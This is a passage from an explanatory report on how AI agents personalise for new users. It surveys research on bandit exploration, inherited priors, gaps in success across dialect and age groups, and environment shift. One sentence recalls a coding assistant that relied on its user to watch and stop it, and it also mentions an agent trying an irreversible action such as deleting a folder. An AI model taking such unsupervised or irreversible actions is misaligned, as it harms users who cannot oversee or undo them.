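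A trial period for every action doesn't fully solve this. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers an agent that tries two actions a fixed number of times each and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. One of the book's exercises is to prove that such an agent may never try one of the actions again, with a probability that depends on the gap between their success rates. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) extends the result to problems where one action's outcome gives information about others. If the problem contains what the paper calls a decoy action, such an agent can get stuck on it permanently, with a probability that does not shrink to zero over time.

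*Thompson sampling*, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, avoids permanent lock-in. The agent keeps a range of plausible success rates for each action, wide where it has little evidence and narrow where it has a lot. Before each choice, it draws one rate at random from each range and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore occasionally tries actions that look poor but are still uncertain. In another example from Russo and colleagues, an agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling would choose the 600-success action 82% of the time and the barely tested one 18% of the time. It would almost never choose the 400-success action, which is almost certainly worse than the 600-success one.

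In the example of the two kinds of answer, with a prior strength of 10 for both, B gets the higher draw about 3% of the time at first. If the agent had tried A 40 times and half the answers had gone well, that chance would rise to about 7%, because A's estimate would have fallen. Once the agent tries B, nine successes in ten tries would raise B's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6, above A's true rate.

A strong prior can still make this very slow. With a strength of 40 for both actions, B starts with about one chance in 8,000 of being chosen, so a user with a few dozen requests would probably leave before the agent tried it. A developer can set this chance. Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, describes a method used at the games company Roblox to choose thumbnail images. The developer picks how often a new image should beat the current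 favourite, and a formula gives the starting estimate that produces that rate. The usual starting estimate of 50% can favour new images so much that too many people see poor ones. Zhao tested the method online in a system that serves millions of users. The test involved new images, not new users, so it shows that developers can control how much an agent experiments, but not how much experimenting suits a new user.

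Sometimes one of an agent's possible actions produces no evidence of whether it was the right choice. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, study an agent that decides which facts about a user to store and can later see whether a fact was useful only if it stored it. For example, an agent whose earlier users had no use for dietary details might discard a note about a new user's allergy and see no sign of the error.

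The researchers measured how well such decisions transfer in synthetic conversation histories of 20 users. They trained a simple model on 19 users to predict which of the twentieth user's facts would be useful, and compared it with a model trained on that user's own facts. The model trained on other users scored 0.62 and the one trained on the user's own facts scored 0.76, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In a second set with longer histories, the scores were 0.67 and 0.72. Other people's needs therefore help predict which facts a new user will need, but the predictions miss a good deal.

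Their remedy starts from the inherited model and rates uncertain facts optimistically, so that the agent stores some of them and learns the outcome. They proved that its total loss over T decisions grows no faster than the smaller of T·ε and d·√T, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε is the error in the starting estimate and d is the number of features that describe a fact. With 10,000 decisions and ten features, the inherited model improves this guarantee only if its error is below about 0.1. The more decisions the agent will make for a user, the more accurate the inherited estimate has to be to improve the guarantee.

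All these remedies have the agent try something that its current estimates do not favour. This is acceptable when the agent is choosing between two styles of explanation, but not when trying the action means deleting a user's folder. For actions that it cannot undo, the agent can collect the same evidence by asking the user.

### Learning groups from last year's students

One way to avoid treating every newcomer as average is to learn several types of user and work out which type each new person resembles. Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, did this for a quiz at a German university, where a new group of students arrives each year and plays for 25 days. Their system, CohortMix-TS, chooses ten questions a day for each student and tries to pick questions that the student will answer correctly. It works in five steps:

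1. It analyses last year's answers to sort the questions into a few types and the students into groups that did well on similar questions.
2. For each group and question type, it calculates last year's success rate and gives it a fixed prior strength, regardless of how many answers lie behind it.
3. A new student has told the system only their faculty. The system calculates the probability that a student of that faculty belongs to each group, and averages the groups' success rates using those probabilities as weights.
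4. It picks question types by Thompson sampling, with adjustments so that a student doesn't see too much of one type or run out of it early.
5. After each session, it revises the probability of each group in light of the student's answers, and recalculates the estimates.

The estimate for each question type still follows the basic formula, except that the inherited rate m changes as the system learns which group the student resembles. The system also adds a share of each new student's results to the group's record, so this year's students influence each other's estimates.

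Lebedeva and colleagues first tested the system on simulated students. Each simulated faculty contained two hidden types who did well on opposite kinds of question, and last year's data gave one type a probability of 65% and the other 35%. A setting called *alignment* controlled how closely last year's preferences matched this year's, from 0 (last year's give no information about this year's) to 1 (they are the same). The table below shows the average reward per question, on a scale from 0 to 1, with alignment at 0.75. The last column gives the shortfall in total reward that one student in ten met or exceeded over 250 questions, compared with a system given every student's true success rates.

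| Method | First 5 sessions | All 25 sessions | Less common type | Shortfall for worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.622 | 0.669 | 0.653 | 19 |
| Mixed groups, never revised | 0.579 | 0.642 | 0.628 | 24 |
| Cold start | 0.576 | 0.639 | 0.638 | 25 |
| Fixed groups | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.506 | 63 |
| Frozen defaults | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.400 | 87 |

"Fixed groups" permanently assigns each student to the most likely group for their faculty, so every student of the less common type is in the wrong group. "Frozen defaults" uses last year's best guess for the faculty and never updates it.

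Both of these methods did better than a cold start in the first five sessions, so a developer who judged them by the first week's average would have kept them. Over all 25 sessions, both did worse than a cold start, and most of the loss fell on users of the less common type. With frozen defaults, the worst-served tenth of users lost at least 87 points of reward over 250 questions.

Most of the full method's improvement came from revising the groups and sharing results among the new students. Students who started from last year's mixed groups, without any later revision of group membership, did only slightly better than a cold start on average, and those of the less common type did slightly worse. A developer who copies only the starting estimates can therefore expect little of the improvement.

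When alignment fell to zero, the full method still raised the average reward in the first five sessions by 0.029 per question compared with a cold start. This gain can't come from last year's preferences, which by design carried no useful direction, but it may come from results the new students shared with each other. However, the shortfall for the worst-served tenth was 12.27 points higher than under a cold start, whereas with perfect alignment it was 19.62 points lower. A developer could therefore see a better average in the first week while last year's defaults were harming the students they fitted worst.

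The simulations also varied the prior strength. With perfect alignment, raising it from 1 to 40 increased the early gain over a cold start from 0.034 to 0.098 per question. With no alignment, the same change reduced the gain from 0.033 to 0.015. At a strength of 1, the gain was about the same at every level of alignment, so a weak prior avoided the reduction caused by poorly aligned history but missed most of the benefit of well-aligned history.

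A second test used real answers to build the simulation. The inherited estimates came from 561 students who played in 2024, and the simulated newcomers behaved like 347 different students who played in 2025. In the first five sessions, the full method's average reward was 0.597, compared with 0.584 for a cold start and 0.565 for random questions. Its lead over the cold start shrank from 0.013 to 0.004 by the last week, as the newcomers' own answers came to outweigh the inherited estimates. The conditions favoured inheritance, because the two groups' success rates had a correlation of 0.985. Both groups attended the same university and answered the same 1,347 questions a year apart, so they differed far less than programmers and shop owners do.

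### The 25-day trial

Lebedeva and colleagues then ran the system with 713 real students who registered, randomly assigning 356 to the full method and 357 to random questions. They set the prior strength to 10, used estimates from 859 earlier players, and began revising a student's group after ten answers.

In the main comparison, students' share of correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points between the first week and days 18 to 24 with the full method, and fell by 1.7 points with random questions. The difference of 6.2 points has a 95% interval from 0.5 to 11.9, which only just excludes zero.

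Only 52 of the 713 students contributed to this result. In all, 385 answered at least one question, and 211 answered at least 30. The researchers then kept only students from the four largest faculty groups who had played in both periods, which left 23 with the full method and 29 with random questions. Once most people have dropped out, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are comparable. When the researchers included all faculties, the difference among 93 students was 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

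Among all 713 students, the full method didn't affect participation. About 53% of the students who got it started the quiz, compared with 55% of those who got random questions. About 31% and 29%, respectively, answered at least 30 questions.

Even a clear result wouldn't have shown what last year's data added, because the comparison group received random questions rather than questions chosen by the same system from a cold start. Students can also answer more questions correctly because the questions are easier, without learning more or enjoying the quiz more. The trial shows that a university can run such a system with real newcomers, but gives little evidence that inherited estimates help them. Better evidence on real groups of people comes from other fields, such as medicine.

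### Turning transfer on only when it helps

A system can also check whether earlier users are a good guide before relying on them. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes CODuel, a tutoring system that does this. Students arrive one after another, and each asks 24 questions. CODuel answers each question in two of six teaching styles, such as a proof, a worked example or a series of guiding questions, and the student chooses one of the two answers. The system starts with no data, so when a new student arrives, the only data it has comes from earlier students.

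CODuel runs two learners side by side. One starts from scratch with each student, and the other starts from a model of all students so far. This model describes the common patterns of preference and how widely students vary around them. It also includes a broad category for students unlike any seen before. After n students, the weight of this category is at least 20 / (20 + n), so it is still at least 20% after 80 students.

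Before each choice, both learners predict which answer the student will pick. After each session, the system compares their predictions over all completed sessions, a check that Puech and colleagues call an evidence gate. The population learner chooses the styles only if at least eight students have finished and its average advantage is more than half the standard error of that advantage. Otherwise, the learner that starts afresh chooses them. The system can also turn transfer off again if a later check fails.

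A language model simulated the students from written profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline or a first-year student too embarrassed to ask. The researchers developed the system on one set of profiles and tested it on three sets of new students, with 350 arrivals in each. They measured *excess regret*, how far the two displayed answers fell short of the two the student would have liked best.

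The benefit grew as more students arrived. Over the first quarter of students, CODuel's excess regret was 14–16% lower than that of a version that learned each student from scratch, and over the last quarter it was 27–31% lower. The from-scratch version's excess regret stayed about the same throughout because it learned nothing from one student to the next. Early students therefore got less help, while their data helped later students.

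To test for harm, the researchers also simulated 300 users whose preferences had nothing in common. Without the gate, CODuel's excess regret was 13% higher than with no transfer. With the gate, it was within 1% of the no-transfer level. Other methods that share information across users had excess regret 48–207% higher than with no transfer. These methods had no similar check and kept applying patterns that did not exist.

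The gate made little difference among the simulated students, who shared some preferences. On one of the three sets, removing it lowered excess regret by 1.5%. It mainly protects against transfer from a population whose preferences are no use to new students. It protects one unusual student in an otherwise similar population less well, because it relies on the average over completed sessions. If transfer helps nine students and harms the tenth, the gate can stay open. Only the broad category for unfamiliar students and the tenth student's own choices then help that student.

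Accurate profiles of earlier students could also mislead a system about new ones. The researchers built a comparison system that stored the preferences of the eight profiles used in development and tried to match each new student to one of them. For students who had one of those profiles, it performed about as well as CODuel. For eight new hand-written profiles, its excess regret was about 11% higher than with no transfer, both at the start and at the end of the run. For two sets of students assembled from a list of traits, its excess regret was 7–8% lower than with no transfer. The system never improved because its profiles were fixed and it did not learn from new students.

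The spread of preferences mattered too. When the researchers replaced CODuel's population model with a single narrow type, excess regret rose by 9–30% on the three sets of new students. The narrow model matched the average student's preferences but allowed for little variation around them, which is equivalent to setting k too high in the basic formula.

No real students took part. Two of the researchers judged 204 pairs of answers on behalf of the described students. The language model agreed with each of them in 73–74% of cases, and they agreed with each other in about 70%. CODuel also came first when a second model played the students, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's quirks but doesn't show how much real students have in common. The researchers wrote the profiles and lists of traits, so they also determined how much there was to transfer. Students may also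 prefer a style that teaches them less.

### Starting estimates written by a language model

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a working recommender in which a language model reads each new comment to produce a starting estimate. Arcanjo and colleagues found that a language model's guesses about new users beat having no assumptions. They also compared those guesses with estimates based on real people's choices, using a statistical model fitted to about 280 to 1,200 other respondents in each dataset. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a new user's choices before seeing any of them. The language model and the statistical model also received basic facts about the user, such as age and income.

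| Choice | No assumptions | Language model | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 26% | 63% | 70% |
| Trips in London | 22% | 62% | 78% |
| New cars, United States | 34% | 52% | 64% |
| New cars, China | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Petrol or electric car | 49% | 54% | 66% |
| Beer | 35% | 48% | 54% |
| Credit cards | 51% | 63% | 75% |

Starting estimates from real respondents were better than the language model's in every case, by 6 to 16 percentage points. Surveying about six users or fewer was enough to match the model's accuracy on every dataset except beer, which took about 65. A developer entering a new market could therefore use a language model's estimates for the first few customers, then replace those estimates with the results of a small survey.

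The advantage over starting with no assumptions also fades quickly. For London trips, electric cars and beer, one observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. For Swiss travel, United States cars and credit cards, a gap of 2 to 4 points remained after the last choice that the researchers observed for every user.

Most of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of the task rather than the person. On four of the seven datasets, the model's estimates were less accurate with facts about the user than with only a description of the choice. For United States cars, accuracy fell from 57% to 52%. An estimate that looks personal because it mentions someone's age and income may therefore be a worse guide than a general one.

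The language model also underestimated its own uncertainty. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each preference. On the Swiss travel data, they had to widen these ranges about sixteenfold before the system learned from users' choices as fast as it did with a range set by hand. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers also made the range too narrow, because the model can give similar answers each time even when users differ. A developer who uses such ranges unadjusted would give the model's estimates far too much weight, and the agent would take much longer to adapt to a user who differs from them.

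Many agents built on language models keep no explicit estimates and only read a user's past choices in the prompt. Arcanjo and colleagues gave the same language model the user's earlier choices and asked it to predict the next ones directly. This approach was never significantly better than the method that turned the model's guess into a starting estimate and updated it by formula, and it was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. On four datasets it fell further behind as more choices arrived. The researchers used a fairly small open model, and stronger ones may learn better from a prompt, but including a new user's history in the prompt doesn't guarantee that an agent will weigh it properly.

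## Which new users are served worse?

An average can hide the users whom a learned default fails, as it did for the less common type of student in Lebedeva and colleagues' simulations. A developer can look for these users with three measures:

- The *success gap* is the difference between groups in how often the agent does what the user wanted.
- The *correction gap* is the difference in how much work each group has to do to get that result, such as repeating a request or undoing an action.
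- The *worst-served outcome* is the result for the users who fare worst, for example the average success rate of the lowest tenth, whatever group they belong to.

Suppose that 90 of an agent's 100 new users resemble the source population and 10 do not. The developer replaces a general default with one learned from the source population:

| | General default | Learned default |
|---|---|---|
| 90 users like the source population | 60% success | 70% success |
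| 10 other users | 60% success | 40% success |
| All 100 users | 60% success | 67% success |

The average rises by 7 points although the smaller group loses 20. Suppose the smaller group then learns to correct the agent and also reaches 70% success, but needs four corrections per task while the larger group needs one. Both groups now succeed equally often, so only the number of corrections shows that the smaller group is still served worse.

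A developer can calculate these gaps only for groups it has recorded, and the worst-served users may share a trait it hasn't recorded. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested health agents on simulated patients with different personalities. The agents were worst at judging urgency when patients were sceptical, stoic or terse. One model averaged 3.15 points with confused patients and 2.52 with sceptical ones. A comparison by age or country might not reveal this.

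Measuring how badly an agent serves its worst-served users takes many observations per user, because some users do badly by chance. If every user had a 50% chance of success on each task and tried four tasks, about one in sixteen would still fail all four.

All three measures also depend on what counts as success. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) covers two case studies of older adults. The participants talked about relief, companionship, trust and independence when describing their use of the agents, and never about completed tasks. Two groups could complete the same number of tasks and still differ in these respects.

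### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that agents succeed more often with some real people than with others. In the study, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers of an online shop and chatted with an agent running on GPT-4o. In one task, the customer wanted to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that worked with a different system. An attempt succeeded only if the agent left the shop's database in exactly the right state and gave the customer all the information the task required.

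The researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, and each participant did four of them. In the United States, they compared White people who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. There were about 40 participants for each combination of age group and dialect, except for the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers, which had 22.

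| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The overall gap is too large to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Its size among older people is less certain. The 22 oldest speakers of African American Vernacular English had about 88 conversations in total, so chance alone could move their 33.4% by roughly ten points in either direction.

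Outside the United States, the researchers recruited only people aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded on 46.2% of tasks in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya. These differences were not statistically significant, but with about 40 people per country, the study could have missed a difference of several points.

The agent's most common mistake was to take the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the right item for the wrong model. This happened in 39.0% of tasks for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. Both groups averaged about 15 turns per conversation, wrote 12 to 13 words per turn and used polite phrases in 19–20% of their turns. By this rough measure, speakers of African American Vernacular English put in about as much effort but had less success.

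The study doesn't show that GPT-4o's source population caused the gap. The model may have learned from far more Standard American English, but the researchers did not examine its training data, and the two groups differed in race as well as dialect. Participants also had to act out a written script. When the researchers read 45 failed conversations with human participants, they attributed 62% of the failures to the user, for reasons such as misunderstanding the task or following only part of it, and 24% to the agent alone. They did not report this split by dialect. A stronger test would be to give the agent the same requests in both dialects, or to retrain it on more conversations in African American Vernacular English and check whether the gap shrinks.

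Seshadri and colleagues mainly studied whether simulated users can stand in for real ones. They compared the agent's success with simulated and real users at each level of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). A developer who tested only with simulated users would therefore have misjudged the agent's success most for AAVE speakers, the group it served worst.

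### Do newer agents have the same gaps?

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and agents have improved a great deal since then. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people try shop and airline tasks from the same benchmark with a newer model, GPT-5.2, which succeeded 63.6% of the time. They did not break the result down by dialect or age, so we can't tell from it whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

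But participants in their study often disagreed with the automatic scoring. They judged 71% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Seshadri and colleagues used the same kind of scoring, so users might have reported a gap larger or smaller than 11 points.

Evidence on 2026 models comes from simulated users. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. Another language model played users from four groups, rewriting each task in the user's own words, answering the agent's questions and rating the result. The agent saw only this conversation. The table shows the average share of a task's requirements that the agents met, and the simulated users' satisfaction from 1 to 5.

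| Who asked | Requirements met | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Original task wording | 68.9% | 4.04 |
| Expert | 50.4% | 3.59 |
| Practical user with a deadline | 44.5% | 3.33 |
| Young adult | 41.4% | 3.42 |
| Older adult | 40.2% | 3.10 |

Stronger models had the gap too. Claude Opus 5.5 met 55.0% of requirements for experts and 43.9% for older adults. A ranking based on the original wording could also mislead a developer choosing an agent for older customers. Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the best results with that wording, meeting 73.4% of requirements, but ranked seventh of nine with older adults.

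Agents did worse partly because users left out requirements. When an agent did worse for an older adult than with the original wording, the main cause in 22.9% of cases was a requirement the user had never mentioned, compared with 6.2% for experts. More often, the agent worked on a requirement the user had stated but got it wrong.

The simulated older adults also had less education and lower incomes than the experts, so the gap isn't due to age alone. Li and colleagues warn that their simulated users may reflect stereotypes, and they caution against generalising the differences to real populations.

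Real older adults phrase requests in ways that benchmarks rarely include. For *ElderBench* (2026), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues collected 249 smartphone requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. About 19% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Another 13% depended on what was on the screen, such as a request to block "this number". The researchers compared these requests with a standard benchmark, which contained neither kind. The benchmark's instructions were written for a test rather than collected from younger users, so younger people may talk like this too.

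Success rates can also leave out tasks that people have given up on. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, followed eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The agent, running on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of their 1,258 commands and partly completed another 34%. A partly completed command can leave the user to work out by ear what has changed and what remains. After repeated failures with advanced formatting in Word, some participants stopped trying similar tasks in the note-taking program OneNote, so those tasks never entered the success rate. The study had no sighted comparison group, so it can't measure a gap between blind and sighted users, but it shows why a developer should count the tasks that people stop attempting.

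Some gaps may come from how people instruct an agent, regardless of its defaults. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The agents had no information about their owners, yet the owners' gender and personality helped explain how well the agents did. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". An agent that learned from fluent users would probably work badly for less fluent users, but a gap between the two groups could exist even if the agent had learned no defaults.

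### When some groups share less data

A group can also get worse starting estimates because fewer of its members agree to share data. Miehling, Nair and colleagues simulated this in *Cookie Consent Has Disparate Impact on Estimation Accuracy* (2023), using an advertising system that served 1,000 users from two groups with different tastes. Users who consented let the system see their cookie, a small file that records browsing and gives a hint about the user's group.

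The system also learned something from the decision to consent. In one of the paper's settings, the groups are the same size and 80% of each group have the cookie typical of it. One group consents 25% of the time and the other 75%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system assigns to a user's true group:

| User's choice | Group that rarely consents | Group that often consents |
|---|---|---|
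| Consents, typical cookie | 57% | 92% |
| Consents, untypical cookie | 8% | 43% |
| Refuses | 75% | 25% |

If both groups consented equally often, a typical cookie would give 80% in either group. With unequal rates, most people who consent belong to the second group, so the system wrongly treats a consenting member of the first group partly as a member of the second. That person shares their data and gets a worse starting estimate than if they had refused. Members of the first group who refuse have a different problem, which is that refusing reveals their group fairly well. In the simulations, these disparities grew with the difference in consent rates.

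The simulation was simple, with one topic per advertisement and user tastes that never changed. The researchers measured errors in the estimates, not harm to users. But real consent rates do differ between groups. Miehling and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of people in Poland and 32% in the United States agreed to tracking, and older people were less willing than younger ones.

Chatbots now ask for similar consent when they offer to remember past conversations. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Black and White men and women in the United States in 2025. More than half of each group said they would turn on each form of personalisation, and the rates were similar across the four groups. Unequal consent may therefore matter little between these groups, but a survey of one country can't show whether it matters between countries.

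What people say beforehand is also a weak guide to what they choose later. In a second study, 800 people put the same 13 questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. After looking at their stored memories, 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would keep using the memory feature. By the end of the study, after they had seen personalised answers, only 26% wanted to keep it on. If one group changes its mind more often than another, consent rates that were equal at first will become unequal.

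### Fair to known users, unfair to new ones

When a developer corrects a system for unfairness, the correction may not reach new users. Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Transferable Fairness for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023) that most work on fair recommendation had covered only users with long histories. This kind of recommendation system represents each user with a profile, a list of numbers learned from past choices. The profile can reveal a user's gender even if nobody tells the system. If women in the old data took more low-paid jobs, for example, the system can learn to recommend such jobs to women.

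One remedy is to train a filter that removes gender from the profiles while a second program tries to guess it. Training continues until the guesses are no better than chance. But the filter has only processed profiles with long histories. A new user's profile is based on a few choices and may look quite different, so the filter may fail to remove gender from it. Li, Wang and colleagues added a step that trains new users' profiles to resemble the filtered ones, until another program can't tell the two kinds apart.

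The method was tested on film and music data by training a program to guess new users' gender from their profiles. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.60–0.68 with ordinary recommenders and 0.52–0.56 with the new method, when both had a little data from the new users. The new method was fairer by this measure, and its recommendations were also slightly more accurate.

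The experiment shows that new users' profiles reveal their gender. It doesn't show that a system fair to known users can become unfair to new ones, because these recommenders had no fairness correction. The test also doesn't measure whether women or men get worse recommendations, so a system could pass it and still have a large gap in success between them.

More recent work, such as *PersonaCUABench* and Lebedeva and colleagues' simulations, directly compares outcomes between users. A developer who checks only that profiles reveal nothing about gender would miss differences in outcomes.

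### Should an agent use age, country or other group traits?

A developer often has a new user's age or country before the user has made any choices, and could use it to pick a better starting point. Suppose an agent has equal numbers of older and younger users. Among the older users, 60% want plain explanations and 40% want technical ones. Among the younger users, 30% want plain explanations and 70% want technical ones. Starting everyone with technical explanations suits 40% of older users and 70% of younger ones, or 55% overall. If the agent starts only the older users with plain explanations, it suits 60% of them, and the overall figure rises to 65%.

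This narrows the success gap from 30 points to 10. But older users who want technical answers were served well by the old default, and now they get the wrong kind of answer because of their age. Supporters of using group traits can point to the average and the smaller gap, while critics can point to the harm to these users.

Supporters also argue that defaults ignoring group traits aren't neutral. When 387 participants in Wang and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for five cuisines, it suggested Italian and Mexican food to 378 of them and Ethiopian food to only four. ChatGPT suggested a dating app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. In the survey, Black respondents and women worried more than White respondents and men about generic answers, and wanted their race or gender taken into account for more questions.

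The same people also worried more about stereotyping. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, in which people from marginalised groups have to choose between answers that ignore their identity and answers that reduce them to it. There is some evidence of such stereotyping. Gemini suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods to men and women, although nobody had asked for gender to affect the answers. Preliminary figures suggest that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and areas with slightly higher incomes.

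Privacy is another objection, especially when the agent has to guess the trait. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men. An agent that guesses wrong serves the user poorly, and even when it guesses correctly it may reveal something the user had kept private.

Supporters can reply that such tests often exaggerate the danger. Most differences between groups in Wang and colleagues' field study were too small to rule out chance. The differences were much larger when the researchers used invented user profiles, as many earlier studies had done. Film suggestions barely varied by race or gender, although 37% of people wanted the suggestions to take their gender into account.

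But knowing more about a person doesn't reliably improve service. Li and colleagues repeated the web-browser test with GPT-6 Astra and showed it each simulated user's full profile, including age, education and income. It gave older adults shorter answers. On tasks to find information, it met 7 percentage points fewer of their requirements than without the profile. On tasks to take an action, any change for users overall was small enough to be due to chance. When Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulated users a name and a city, the results moved closer to those of real people in India but further from those of real people in Kenya.

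Critics often suggest that agents ask the user instead. Bose and colleagues' five questions, described earlier, show that this can work when the system has learned which questions to ask. Requiring the agent to ask a question is not enough. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one before acting, the share of the simulated users' requirements it met fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Across all nine models in the main test, only 24% of the agents' questions were about something the user had left out.

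A trait is easier to defend as a starting point if the agent gives it little initial weight, so that a few of the user's own choices outweigh it. The developer should also check that using the trait helps the group concerned, including its less typical members. Relying on users to correct the agent works better for dinner suggestions than for housing or credit. A user can reject a cuisine at once, but a woman who never sees the neighbourhoods that a chatbot suggests to men doesn't know there is anything to correct.

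## What goes wrong when the new environment differs from the old one?

An agent's learned default can fail because its surroundings have changed, regardless of who the user is. Examples come from a cooking game, a hospital warning system and a fleet of self-driving cars, but some show more clearly than others that the change caused the failure. The best evidence would come from a test that changes only the environment, not the task or the scoring, and compares the agent with one that learned in the new environment.

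### Agents that learned to cook with copies of themselves

In the video game Overcooked, players share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version to study how well agents work with people. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

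Developers often train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This has produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to explain why cooperation is harder. In the competitive game, the agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 if a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the move that earns 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but they both get 1 if a human partner makes a mistake.

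Self-play also produces *conventions*, ways of coordinating that work only if both partners follow them, as two copies of the same agent do. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. People used both, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on both partners moving in the same direction during a given part of the task. People went either way, and an agent would keep colliding with its human partner until the person moved aside.

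To measure the effect, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in two and trained a model to imitate human play on each half. A new agent practised with the first model and was then tested with the second, which stood in for an unfamiliar person.

The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the stand-in. The agent that had practised with the first imitation did much better with the stand-in than they did. The researchers also trained an agent directly with the stand-in, to see how well any agent could do with such a partner. The self-play agents fell well short of that agent's score, so the stand-in's mistakes can't explain the whole drop.

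The researchers then had 60 people each play in all five kitchens with one of three agents. Two of the agents had trained only with other agents, one by self-play and the other in a changing population. The third had trained with the human imitation. It did better than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people learned to work around the other agents' conventions, which the human imitation could not do.

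The agent trained with an imitation of people gained less in two kitchens where the imitation predicted people's moves badly. A separate agent planned each move using the first imitation as its model of the partner, and it got stuck in loops when paired with the slightly different stand-in. A developer who trains an agent with simulated users faces the same risk if real users behave differently.

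Of the three cases, this one comes closest to isolating the cause, because only the partner changed, while the kitchen, rules and scoring stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues consider one other explanation, which is that human imitations behave erratically, so practising with one may have helped the agent by exposing it to more situations, whether or not the imitation resembled a person. They think this is unlikely, because training in a population should also have made an agent more robust but did not solve the problem. They accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

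*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tried to supply that range by training an agent called CoMeDi on a deliberately varied set of conventions. It tested CoMeDi and three other agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored an average of 3.25 with an expert human partner. Only CoMeDi beat that score, and the margin was barely significant. Of 5,000 situations from these games, only 2,349 clearly matched one of the conventions, so some of CoMeDi's advantage may have come from wider experience rather than from practising the right convention.

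Partners can also differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners who all pursued the highest score, which meant making onion soup. When it played with a person making tomato soup, it ignored this and made onion-tomato mixtures that matched no order and earned nothing. The paper recommends adding training partners whose preferences lower their score. In *CooT* (2025), the agent instead infers a new partner's habits from the game so far.

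Unlike these cooks, agents built on language models can ask their partner a question, and they start with many human conventions because they have learned from a great deal of human writing. But the coding assistant in the opening example also relied on the convention that its users would watch it and stop it when necessary, which the shop owner did not know.

### A sepsis warning used in hundreds of hospitals

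Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The model is not an agent. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and several groups of researchers have since tested it on patients outside its training data.

An *external validation* tests a model on people or places that played no part in building it. A common measure is the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so random guessing gets 0.5. External validations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

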